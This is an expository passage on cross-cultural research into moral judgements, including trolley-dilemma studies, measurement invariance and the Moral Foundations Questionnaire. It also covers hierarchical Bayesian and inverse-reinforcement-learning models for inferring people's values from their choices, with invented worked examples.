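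Overall willingness to sacrifice somebody also varied widely. The United States was among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least willing Eastern ones, so studies that compared only these countries have probably exaggerated the difference between East and West. Willingness was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with a correlation of 0.67 for Switch. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because people regard those who endorse the sacrifice as less trustworthy, as other research has found, and a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace. If so, a low rate of sacrifice in a country may reflect worry about what others will think rather than less concern for the five workers.

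In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) looked for the cause of the ordering with experiments in 45 countries. Participants rated the sacrifice on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). Some read a version in which the person must use physical force against the victim, and others read one without force. Force lowered the average rating by 0.85 points in Eastern countries, 1.10 in Southern ones and 0.59 in Western ones. It also lowered ratings in all three groups in a parallel story about a speedboat and swimmers.

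The team also tested whether force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others instead of a side effect. The evidence that it does was very strong in Western countries. In the trolley stories, the evidence fell just short of the team's standard in Southern countries and was weak in Eastern ones. Adding participants who already knew such dilemmas made the Southern evidence strong but left the Eastern evidence inconclusive. The team found no strong link between these judgements and how collectivist a culture is.

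These conclusions depend on a small part of the sample. The researchers excluded more than half of the 27,502 participants because they already knew about moral dilemmas of this kind, and others because they failed attention checks or misunderstood the task. The main test of force in the trolley story used only 1,569 people. The effect of force also appeared when the researchers kept the people who knew the dilemmas, so the exclusions probably did not create it.

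According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, Bago and colleagues found that people in all 45 countries studied preferred sacrifice in the Switch dilemma to sacrifice in the Footbridge dilemma. The review also describes a study in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, where indigenous participants were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) found that English and Chinese participants were both more willing to flip a switch than to push somebody, but the Chinese participants were less willing to flip the switch.

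Jiang and Harvey also asked participants to estimate how many people out of 100 would find the action acceptable. Both groups thought others would accept it more readily than they would do it themselves, and the gap was larger among the Chinese participants. The researchers conclude that the Chinese participants were more influenced by what they expected others to think. In another variation, severe but temporary injuries replaced all the deaths. This made no clear difference to the answers, which suggests that people responded more to how the harm came about than to how bad it was.

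Awad and colleagues attribute the common ordering to basic cognitive processes because it appears in so many cultures. Jiang and Harvey reply that no direct evidence supports this explanation. Nearly everyone in the 42-country study had internet access and an interest in moral puzzles, and a third of them were young, college-educated men. People with so much in common could have learned similar judgements from one another. However, Bago and colleagues cite research in small-scale societies where intention also affected people's judgements, although Barrett's team found that its influence varies considerably.

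A rule based only on the number of survivors would give the same answer in all three trolley cases. The cross-national results are good evidence that most people also respond to something else. This could be sympathy for a victim they would have to touch, a rule against killing, or fear of seeming dangerous.

### One scale used in two ways

Researchers can ask about dispositions more directly with questionnaires, for example by asking people how far they agree, on a scale from 1 to 7, with the statement "It troubles me when a neighbour goes hungry". Comparing answers between societies requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that the answers relate to the disposition in the same way in every group. People with the same level of concern will then tend to give the same answer wherever they live.

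In an invented example, villagers' actual concern for hungry neighbours runs from 0 to 10, but the researcher sees only their answers. People in village A answer 1 + 0.6 × concern. People in village B might consider it bad manners to stress their own virtues and answer a point lower than equally concerned people in village A. Or they might avoid both ends of the scale and answer 2.5 + 0.3 × concern.

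| Actual concern | Answer in village A | Village B, one point lower | Village B, avoiding the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

If people in village B answer a point lower, their average will be lower even if both villages are equally concerned. The researcher can still compare people within each village, since a difference of three units of concern changes the answer by 1.8 points in both. If the villagers avoid the ends of the scale, that comparison fails too, because the same difference in concern changes their answers by only 0.9 points.

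Nobody can observe a disposition such as concern directly, so statisticians measure it with several statements. They first check whether answers to the same statements vary together in each group (*configural* invariance). They then check whether a given difference in the disposition changes the answers by the same amount in each group (*metric* invariance), and whether people with equal dispositions give equal answers regardless of group (*scalar* invariance). Comparing the averages of two groups requires scalar invariance. These checks find statements that behave differently from the rest, so they can miss an answering habit that affects all the statements equally and looks the same as a real difference between the groups.

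The ratings in Bago and colleagues' trolley study have the same problem. If people in one region rate everything a point lower, the difference between the versions with and without force stays the same. But people in the two regions may also use the nine points differently, so the figures of 1.10 and 0.59 don't show that force bothers Southern participants almost twice as much as Western ones.

### Comparing oneself with one's neighbours

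People often judge themselves against those around them. Someone who shares a third of their food may feel generous in a village where most people share a tenth and stingy in one where most people share half. Steven Heine and his colleagues called this the *reference-group effect* in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002). Likert scales run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

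Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but standard questionnaires did not show this difference. When the researchers told participants which group to compare themselves with, the expected difference became larger. Differences were also larger between cultural groups within one country than between countries, as one would expect if people in the same country judge themselves by a more similar standard.

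In the extreme case, each person answers 4 plus the difference between their own generosity and the local average. The average answer is then exactly 4 in every society, however generous or selfish its members are. A machine that treated equal averages as evidence of shared dispositions would rate all societies as equally generous. Questions about specific amounts or actions reduce this problem, as do choices like those in the trolley cases, because respondents do not have to decide what counts as "a lot".

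### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham and colleagues (2011) presented in *Mapping the Moral Domain*, is one of the most widely used questionnaires about moral values. It is based on *moral foundations theory*, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed. According to the theory, moral judgements build on several intuitive concerns that people in all cultures can develop to different degrees. The questionnaire has 30 scored items about five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. People rate how relevant different considerations are to their judgements of right and wrong, and how much they agree with a set of moral statements.

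Researchers who tested the Moral Foundations Questionnaire internationally disagreed about how well it worked. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) found support for its five moral concerns in 30 societies, but how strongly individual items related to those concerns differed between Western and other societies. Iurino and Saucier (2020) could not confirm the five-part structure in data from 27 countries. Under either finding, the questionnaire does not support ranking countries by their average care or fairness scores.

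In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari and colleagues (2023) used data from 25 populations to revise the questionnaire. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Their most important change was dividing fairness into *equality*, the view that people should get the same, and *proportionality*, that people should get what they have earned. A community that shares a hunted animal equally and one that gives more to those who contributed more could both rate fairness as very important, and a single fairness score would hide their disagreement.

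The revised questionnaire performed well across the 19 populations in the team's main comparison. The team tested it for approximate equivalence, which allows some items to behave differently in some groups. This standard is weaker than exact scalar invariance but more realistic with so many populations. The team also found that the connections between the six concerns varied across cultures, so two populations could have the same score for care and still differ in which other values are linked to it.

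### What a machine would learn about fairness and sympathy

A machine trained only on these answers would predict that people in a new country would rather save more lives than fewer, and that they would be more willing to flip a switch than to push a man off a bridge. Both predictions would probably hold in a culture left out of the training data, at least among people who use the internet. The machine should remain uncertain about how willing people there are overall to sacrifice one person to save others until it has some local data.

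The model's idea of fairness would be much less reliable. It would learn from the Moral Machine to value women over men, executives over homeless people, and dogs over criminals. Respondents could not choose impartiality, which Wilson counts as part of fairness, so it would appear only as a weak or missing preference. The model would learn from the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire that people care about fairness, but not whether they mean equal shares or earned ones.

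Sympathy would be harder still to learn from these answers. They don't show whether a respondent felt distress at choosing a victim or was playing for fun. Nobody gave up anything to save a character, whereas the employees who reported lost wallets at least had to write to the owner. Respondents also had no personal connection to the characters, so their answers reveal little about whether people care equally about relatives, neighbours and strangers.

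Pooling the answers adds a further distortion. The 130 countries in the cluster analysis had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each, so if all answers were simply pooled, the largest country sample would count over 4,000 times as much as the smallest. Researchers have since fitted a statistical model to Moral Machine data that estimates individuals and their countries together, which can reduce this imbalance, but the model cannot estimate how many respondents would have chosen equal treatment.

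## A statistical model that separates shared from cultural values

Fitting a reward model to pooled answers can make the majority's norm look like a shared value. A *hierarchical Bayesian model* avoids this by recording each person's group. It jointly estimates the values of individuals, the values of their groups and what the groups have in common, so the estimates at each level inform the others. "Bayesian" means the model starts with a probability for each possible set of values, called a *prior*, and revises these probabilities as data come in.

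Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed such a model to explain how children learn whose welfare matters and how much. Children watch a few people make a few decisions, yet they form views about how to treat people they have never met. The researchers argue that children infer the general principles behind what adults do instead of copying particular acts.

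### Giving weight to other people's welfare

The model assigns a number, R, to how well off each person is in a given outcome. A completely selfish person i would rank outcomes by R_i alone. Other people rank them by

U_i = (1 − γ_i) × R_i + γ_i × (sum over everybody else of α_ij × R_j)

γ_i measures how much person i cares about others in general, and α_ij is the weight that i gives to person j. Both lie between 0 and 1. The formula can be made recursive by replacing R_j with U_j, so that i also cares about the people j cares about. The main simulations used only the simpler version with R_j.

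A learner who had to find a separate α for every pair of people would know nothing about how to treat a newcomer. The model therefore builds α out of six relations: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (two people who help each other) and indirect reciprocity (two members of a wider circle of cooperators). Each person has a weight, w, for each relation. The weight on self determines γ_i, which equals 1 − w_self, and the other weights add up:

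α_ij = φ_ij + (sum of the weights of all relations that hold between i and j)

The term φ_ij stands for feelings about a particular person, such as love, that the relations don't explain.

In an invented example, a woman puts a weight of 0.50 on herself, 0.20 on kin, 0.15 on her in-group and 0.05 on each of the other three relations. She can give up food worth 1 to her so that someone else gains 3. Helping changes her utility by −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × α × 3.

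| Recipient | Relations that hold | α | Change in her utility | Chance that she helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | Kin, in-group, all people | 0.40 | +0.10 | 62% |
| A neighbour | In-group, all people | 0.20 | −0.20 | 27% |
| An outsider | All people | 0.05 | −0.43 | 11% |

The last column comes from a rule for noisy choice:

P(option a) = exp(β × U_a) / (sum over all options of exp(β × U))

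With two options, this is the formula that reward models use, except that β multiplies the scores. People choose at random if β is 0 and always take the option with the highest utility if β is very large. The table uses a β of 5.

The woman helps an outsider about one time in nine, so a single act reveals little about her weights. Many acts toward different people reveal much more. A learner who has worked out her weight on kin can then predict how she will treat a cousin who arrives tomorrow.

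### Individuals drawn around a group norm

The next step connects people within a group. The model assumes that the weights of each member i of group g come from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the average, w_g, the group norm, and Σ_g describes how much members differ from it. After drawing the weights, the computer rescales them so that they are positive and add up to 1. The norm is an average of what members value, which can differ from what a community enforces, since people may go along with a rule that few of them privately favour.

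To learn, the model works backwards from choices with Bayes' rule:

P(weights | choices) ∝ P(choices | weights) × P(weights)

The learner doesn't know the group norm in advance, so it starts with an initial estimate, finds individual weights that explain each person's choices without being too far from the norm, recalculates the norm from those weights, and repeats. It also has to infer who has a reciprocal relationship with whom, because the model assumes that learners can see who is kin or in-group but not who returns whose favours. The estimate for a person stays close to the group norm if the learner has seen only two of their decisions, but after hundreds it depends mostly on what they did.

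### What the simulations showed

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 20 simulated people split evenly into two groups. The learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, most of them by its own kin and in-group. In some decisions, a person could accept a loss so that somebody else gained more, and in others, a person chose which of two others would benefit. The learner quickly recovered the weights of its kin and in-group but remained quite uncertain about the other group. It identified the wider circle of cooperators quickly but was slower and less accurate at finding pairs of individuals who reciprocated.

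The simulations were run under conditions that favoured the learner. The computer generated the choices with the same formulas that the learner used to interpret them, so the learner's assumptions about how people decide could not be wrong. The choices also contained little noise. Costs averaged 10, and at those stakes a β of 5 means that even a small preference almost always determines the choice, so the woman in the example would pay 10 to give her brother 20 less than 1% of the time. Most importantly, the two groups had similar values, so the simulations could not show how well the model separates shared values from those that differ between groups.

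Other simulations followed values over generations. Learners moved their weights toward those of the people they cared about and also adjusted them to fit their own attachments. Someone who gives outsiders little weight but comes to love one of them can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to all people. Each simulated society began with heavy weights on kin and in-group. When a quarter of each generation became attached to somebody chosen at random, the weights on all people and indirect reciprocity dominated within three generations. When people formed attachments mainly to those they met often, this took about ten generations. Without the adjustment for attachments, the weights hardly changed.

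These results follow from the equations and are not evidence about real societies. But they raise a problem with looking for shared dispositions in data from a single generation. Two societies could give strangers the same weight because contact with outsiders had recently changed both, and such data would not distinguish this from a disposition that both had always had.

### A version fitted to Moral Machine choices

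*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to real answers from the Moral Machine. Its characters are not the respondent's relatives or friends, so the researchers replaced the six relations with 18 features, such as young, old, female, doctor and non-human. They specified by hand which characters had which features. The utility of an outcome is the sum of the weights on the features of those who survive, and the difference between the two outcomes' utilities determines the probability of swerving.

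Individual weights again vary around a group average, but in this version they can be negative, and the prior for the group average is centred on zero. The model also estimates how the weights are correlated. If people who value infants also tend to value pregnant women, a person's answer about one helps the model estimate how much they value the other.

The researchers selected 10,000 respondents and kept the first 13 judgements from each. From this pool they drew samples of 4 to 128 people, used eight judgements per person to fit the model, and predicted the other five. They compared the full model with three simpler benchmarks.

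| Model | What has a weight | Separate weights for each person | Group average informs individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Individual characters | No | No |
| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | No | No |
| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | Yes | No |
| Full model | Abstract features | Yes | Yes |

As the samples grew, predictions improved for every model except benchmark 3, which treats each person as unrelated to the others. It estimates a person's 18 weights from that person's eight answers alone, which are far too few. Kim and colleagues attribute the full model's advantage over benchmark 3 to the group level and its advantage over benchmark 2 to individual differences. They show the accuracies only as curves on a graph, so it is hard to tell exactly how large the advantages are.

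The researchers predicted further answers from the same people they had used to fit the model, rather than answers from a held-out culture. They treated everyone in a sample as one group, regardless of country. They also fitted the model to 99 Danes as an illustration and found that individuals varied around the Danish average. Neither analysis compares groups, so neither can show what cultures share.

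Kim and colleagues also looked at how long 1,727 American respondents took to decide. People tended to answer faster when the model's prediction was further from 50%. The researchers see this as support for the idea that the model describes how people weigh such dilemmas. The support is fairly weak, because any model that predicts choices well should make predictions further from 50% in easy cases, which people tend to answer faster.

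The hand-picked features are a more serious limitation, because the model can only learn weights for features somebody thought to include. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) looked for what such a model might miss, using 15.2 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. A hand-built model with weights for characters, swerving and illegal crossing predicted 75.6% of choices correctly, while a neural network with no built-in moral theory predicted 76.8%.

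Agrawal and colleagues then searched for dilemmas where the hand-built model and the network disagreed most. Comparing the hand-built model directly with the data would have misled them. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 respondents appeared to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The 99% result was probably noise, and the network did not reproduce it.

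The disagreements pointed to missing features. Respondents generally prioritized humans over animals, but this priority didn't fully extend to criminals. They also made allowances for children crossing illegally, but these largely disappeared if an adult was crossing with them. With these and other additions, the hand-built model matched the network's 76.8%. The gain was only 1.2 percentage points, but a car maker would want to know that people tend to exclude criminals from a protection they give other humans. The network did worse than the hand-built models when data were scarce, so for a small society with a few hundred recorded choices, researchers may have little alternative to choosing features themselves.

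### A third level for what cultures have in common

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention that group norms might themselves vary around something universal. All groups might give kin a high weight, for example, and differ more in how much weight they give the in-group. They did not test this idea, so what follows is only an illustration with invented numbers. For each weight, the extra level is

w_g ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

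where μ is the average across cultures and τ is the spread between them. A weight with a clearly positive μ and a small τ is a candidate for a shared disposition. A weight with a large τ depends mostly on local norms.

Suppose researchers estimate the weight people give to strangers' welfare in five cultures and get 0.15, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the typical error from asking only some of the people. The average is 0.30. The variance of the five estimates is 0.0125, of which sampling error should account for 0.05², or 0.0025. The remaining 0.0100 is the estimated variance between cultures, so its square root, τ, is about 0.10.

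The model now revises the estimates for the five cultures. Real differences make up 0.0100/0.0125, or 80%, of the variance, so the model keeps 80% of each culture's distance from the average. The highest estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.42, and the lowest rises from 0.15 to 0.18. This adjustment, called *shrinkage*, makes sense because the highest of several estimates is more likely to be too high than too low.

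For a sixth culture without any data, the best guess for the weight is 0.30. The uncertainty combines the variance between cultures (0.0100) with the uncertainty about the average (0.0125/5, or 0.0025), which gives a standard deviation of about 0.11. Zero is nearly 2.7 standard deviations below the best guess, so the probability that the weight is positive is about 0.996.

The weights for a rule such as "serve elders first" could follow a very different pattern. Say they are −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 in the five cultures, where a negative weight means that people prefer to serve elders later. The average is 0, so the weight in a new culture is as likely to be negative as positive. If the standard errors are again 0.05, then τ is about 0.31 and nearly all the variation is real, so shrinkage only moves the highest weight from 0.40 to 0.39. Unlike a pooled model, the hierarchical model captures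 the wide spread as well as the average, so a machine that used it would have reason to ask about local custom before deciding whom to serve first.

The figure of 0.996 applies to a culture's average, not to every person in it. If individual weights within a culture averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.30, about 16% of its members would place a negative weight on strangers' welfare.

### How little five cultures reveal

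The calculation treats the spread of 0.10 as known, but five cultures are too few to estimate it precisely. If the weights follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the spread, τ, runs from about 0.04 to 0.32. At the upper end, the probability that a new culture has a positive weight falls to about 80%.

The same problem arises in *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of several studies much as this example combines cultures. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes a common correction that replaces the bell curve with a t distribution, which has fatter tails. With five cultures, this correction raises the chance of meeting a culture without positive concern for strangers from about 1 in 270 to 1 in 27. It also widens the 95% range for a new culture's weight from 0.08–0.52 to −0.06–0.66, which includes zero. A simulation study, *Random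 effects meta‐analysis*, found that when results vary a lot, the conventional confidence interval for the average needs at least ten studies to be reasonably reliable.

A prior can help when there are few groups. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) used data on the effects of test coaching in eight schools. A prior that treated all values of the spread between schools as equally likely worked well with all eight. With only three, it allowed implausibly large spreads, and Gelman recommends a prior that gives such values somewhat less weight. For cultures, this would mean deciding beforehand how much human societies could plausibly differ. That decision should not be based on the same data, and with five cultures it could noticeably affect the answer.

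The shape of the distribution is also an assumption. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* notes that a Bayesian analysis can allow for uncertainty about the average and the spread, but not about the choice of distribution, which is hard to defend with few studies. Suppose one culture in twenty has no concern for strangers and the rest cluster around 0.3. A random sample of five would include no culture of the rare kind 77% of the time, and a bell curve fitted to that sample would give no sign that such cultures exist.

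Holding out one culture from the same numbers shows how thin the evidence is. Without the culture at 0.45, the other four average 0.26, with a smaller spread of 0.07. Under the bell curve, these four give a predicted range of 0.08 to 0.45 for the missing culture's estimate. The predicted sign is correct, but the actual estimate is at the edge of the range.

These calculations also assume that the five cultures are independent, but real cultures rarely are. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* makes this point about nations, the usual unit of comparison in large surveys. Cultures can resemble each other because they share an ancestor or because they are neighbours. Suppose common ancestry gives the five cultures' weights a correlation of 0.5 with one another. The estimate of the worldwide average is then no more precise than one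 from 1.7 independent cultures. The five cultures also understate the worldwide spread, because related cultures differ less than unrelated ones. After correcting for both effects, the probability that an unrelated culture has a positive weight is about 0.95, even with the bell curve.

Researchers can build relatedness between cultures into the model. A complete family tree of cultures would be ideal, but *Parasites and politics* demonstrates a simpler approach that arranges cultures in a hierarchy based on readily available information. It argues that even a rough hierarchy is better than assuming all cultures are equally closely related. In the model above, this would add a level for cultural families between the cultures and μ.

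### Concern for others as an assumption

The 2017 model also cannot learn whether everybody has some concern for others, even with data from more cultures. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues treat the inclination to give some weight to others' welfare as part of the universal core of morality and "not something that needs to be inferred". They build this assumption into the model by rescaling all the weights to be positive. The claim that everybody has some concern for others therefore has a probability of 1 before any data arrive, and under Bayes' rule no data can change a probability of 1.

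If the model were trained on data from a society where nobody ever gave up anything for anyone else, it would infer a weight on self close to 1 and tiny positive weights on the other relations. It cannot represent negative weights, such as those in the example about elders, so if people gave things up to harm outsiders, it would have to treat this as noise. The model assumes that people have some concern for others, and can learn only how much they have and how they distribute it.

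This choice has a reasonable defence. The researchers wanted to explain how children learn the priorities of their own society, and they cite research suggesting that even infants recognise helpful behaviour. The model can also estimate that concern for strangers is negligible, which for most purposes is equivalent to estimating none. Every learner needs some assumptions, and the researchers argue that a machine with too little structure would learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too much could not represent the variety of real moral views.

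This defends the model as an account of learning, but it doesn't make the model's output evidence for Wilson's claim that sympathy is natural to people everywhere. If a model fitted this way showed that people in each of fifty societies cared about others, that result would come partly from its designers' assumptions, though the sizes of the weights would still be informative.

### What a model would need to discover concern

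Such a model would have to allow zero and negative weights and assign a meaningful prior probability to no concern. The five-culture illustration partly meets these requirements because its bell curve extends below zero. Its data could have provided evidence against concern for strangers but did not. If all five true weights were zero, the lowest estimate would be three standard errors too high and the highest would be nine.

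The model would also need other explanations for helpful behaviour. In the five-culture example, the number 0.30 measures concern only because the researchers attached it to strangers' welfare. Anything else that makes people help strangers would raise it too. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) collects formulas in which people care about doing the right thing rather than about others' welfare. One formula adds to a person's own payoff a term for how appropriate their society considers the action. Another adds a term for what the person thinks is right.

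A model that included both kinds of motive might use

utility of an action = own payoff + c × other person's gain + n × social approval

Suppose that when a villager shares food, the giver loses 1, the recipient gains 3, and approval counts as 1. A villager who cares about others but not about approval (c = 0.5, n = 0) gains 0.5 in utility from sharing. So does a villager who cares only about approval (c = 0, n = 1.5). With β at 1, both share 62% of the time, and researchers could not tell them apart with any amount of data on this one situation. If the recipient gained only 1 while approval stayed the same, the first villager would share 38% of the time and the second still 62%. Researchers would have to measure approval separately, for instance by asking people in each society how appropriate they consider the action. Otherwise they could fit any pattern of sharing by adjusting the approval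 term.

Reputation also needs its own term. The 2017 model assumes that people don't plan for the later consequences of their actions, and it attributes any reputational benefit to one of the two kinds of reciprocity. A man who shares meat so that his neighbours won't call him greedy would therefore seem to value their welfare. Help can also depend on resemblance. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) found that cooperation emerged in evolutionary simulations with agents that cooperate with others they infer to be like themselves. A model without a term for perceived similarity could misclassify this conditional help as general concern.

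The 2017 model takes the measure of welfare, R, as given, and its designers leave learning it to future work. If a society cares a great deal about proper burial but researchers count only food, the researchers will underestimate how much its members do for one another. Kim and colleagues make a related suggestion, to infer features from the data using statistical methods that add new ones when the existing set fits poorly. This could reveal a feature that nobody had thought of, though a person would still have to interpret it.

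Finally, the choices have to be varied enough. In the simulated decisions where a person could pay to help somebody, the only alternative was to do nothing. A spiteful person and an indifferent one would both refuse to help, so their choices would look the same. Inferring concern would require data from many societies that are not closely related, with chances to help, to do nothing and to harm, and with costs and benefits that vary separately. Even then, two people with the same concern might choose differently because they have different beliefs about who is hungry or what would help.

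## Why choices alone do not reveal the values behind them

A villager carries a pot of food past a hungry neighbour's house without stopping. She may not care about him, or she may think he has eaten, have too little for her own children, or have forgotten that he is ill. Her choice depends on her values, beliefs, circumstances and mistakes, so an observer who sees only that she walked past can't tell whether she cares about him.

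The values behind a choice are *identifiable* if enough data would rule out every explanation but one. If they are not identifiable, collecting more data of the same kind won't settle which explanation is right.

### One number and four unknowns

In an invented example, the villager shares her food with probability

P(share) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (5 × c × h − k)))

Here c is how much she cares about the neighbour, h is how likely she thinks it is that he is hungry, k is how much she loses by giving the food away, and β is how reliably she does what she thinks best. The 5 is the benefit of a meal to a hungry man.

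| Explanation | c | h | k | β | Shares | Shares once she knows he is hungry | Shares if she also gets the food back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares a lot but doubts he is hungry | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 97% | 98% |
| Cares a little and is sure he is hungry | 0.20 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 62% | 73% |
| Cares more but has little to spare | 0.40 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 62% | 62% | 88% |
| Cares least and rarely makes mistakes | 0.15 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 62% | 62% | 82% |

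An observer who knew only that she shares 62% of the time could not tell which of the four rows explains her choices, although she cares more than five times as much in the first as in the last. The observer could learn more by changing the situation. Telling her that the neighbour is hungry distinguishes the first explanation from the others, and replacing the food she gives away distinguishes the other three from one another.

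These tests work because the formula assumes that she does what she thinks best, apart from mistakes. Without that assumption, inferring her values from her choices is much harder.

### Five explanations that predict the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is. Unlike any real researcher, this observer knows the person's complete *policy*, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to explain the policy with a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

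Suppose the villager shares her food when her neighbour is hungry, unless she is exhausted, and keeps it when he has eaten. At least five pairs fit this policy.

| What she wants | How she plans | What a machine serving her wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| The hungry to eat | Sensibly, but forgets when exhausted | Remind her |
| The hungry to go without | Picks the worst option for her aims, except when exhausted | Keep food from the neighbour |
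| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Anything |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Leave her alone |
| To avoid everything she does | Always picks the worst option for her aims | Stop her |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. A held-out culture test scores predictions, so it could not choose between them either.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of competing explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a pair's planner on its reward function reproduces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs consist of little more than the shortest description of the policy and a brief instruction, so they are among the simplest possible. The second pair is the first with a minus sign added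 to both the reward function and the planner, so it is about as simple as the first.

The proof depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and everything else takes pages of code, so the result covers only languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the last three, mainly because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person over time. Their case would hold even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, because its opposite would be almost as simple, and a machine that confused the two would work against everything the villager wants.

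### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. People already make such assumptions when they call one neighbour forgetful and another spiteful. Because these judgements often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some of the assumptions.

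Machine learning researchers usually assume, as in the formula above, that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption excludes the second and fifth pairs in the table, but it also treats regular mistakes as values. If the villager always forgets her neighbour when she is exhausted, the assumption implies that she doesn't want to feed him then.

Researchers can instead model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate them together with the person's preferences. This works only for biases that researchers think to include. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recommends a more general assumption called *resource rationality*, that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. Forgetting a neighbour when exhausted fits this assumption, but working out the best option and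 then choosing the worst does not, because it takes as much thought as choosing the best and gains nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that resource rationality may avoid the problem, and researchers who use it still need to know what people find difficult.

How a person reaches a decision can also be informative. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls instead of folding. She may want money and judge from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may have the opposite aim, to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger. If Alice were a computer program, her code might reveal whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's manner, provided that its variables meant what their names suggested, but a human brain has no such labels. An easier approach would be to watch Alice when she already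 knows Bob's cards.

### One agent in several mazes

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) mathematically distinguish two reasons why observers cannot determine a reward function from behaviour. The first is harmless, since shifting or rescaling all the rewards changes the units but not the behaviour. The second is that an environment may not offer the choices that would distinguish two reward functions.

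In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y along the way. The agent's choices in a second maze can show that y has some value, and its choices in a third can show how much. Suppose each step reduces the value of a reward by 20%, y is 4 steps away, and the agent stays wherever it arrives. If it goes to x when x is 10 steps away but prefers y when x is 11 steps away, y must be worth between about 21% and 26% as much as x.

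An experimenter who could build any environment would need only a few to measure how much an agent values each place. The experimenter first offers direct choices between places to find the best and the worst. For every other place, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent switches to the gamble when the chance of the best reaches 30%, it values the place at 0.3, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each answer halves the range of possible values, so seven rounds are enough to find a value to within 1%, and a single environment can test all the places at once.

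Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic experimenter who could only move the walls of a maze with 100 squares. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best result from a single maze was off by more than 5 points on at least one square. They report that using a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, was effective. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh use several tasks to predict what an agent would want in new ones. They note that the ambiguity remains if a person and a machine work on only one task, even when the person actively helps the machine learn.

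Amin and Singh's results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's because Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally. They therefore start with a known planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer lacks.

### Societies as mazes

The most hopeful argument for learning shared dispositions from cross-cultural data assumes that people everywhere have the same concern for others but live with different food supplies, dangers and family arrangements. Each society would then be like a different environment for the same agent, and comparing many societies could narrow down what people value. But Amin and Singh's method has four requirements, and societies may fail to meet any one of them.

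The method requires the agent to have the same reward function in every maze. Researchers want to find out whether societies share a reward function, but if they assume this, the method can only report a shared one. The assumption is partly testable, because each society's choices rule out some reward functions. If only the constant function, which fits any behaviour, were left, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong. A researcher who instead lets every society have its own reward function faces the same problem as someone studying a single maze. The hierarchical model falls between these extremes by letting values vary around a common average.

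To infer values from choices, we must also assume that the agent acts optimally and that the observer knows where each action leads. People in different societies may make different mistakes and hold different beliefs about their surroundings. If villagers think a well is cursed and the researcher thinks it is clean, their refusal to give a thirsty stranger water from it will look like indifference to the researcher.

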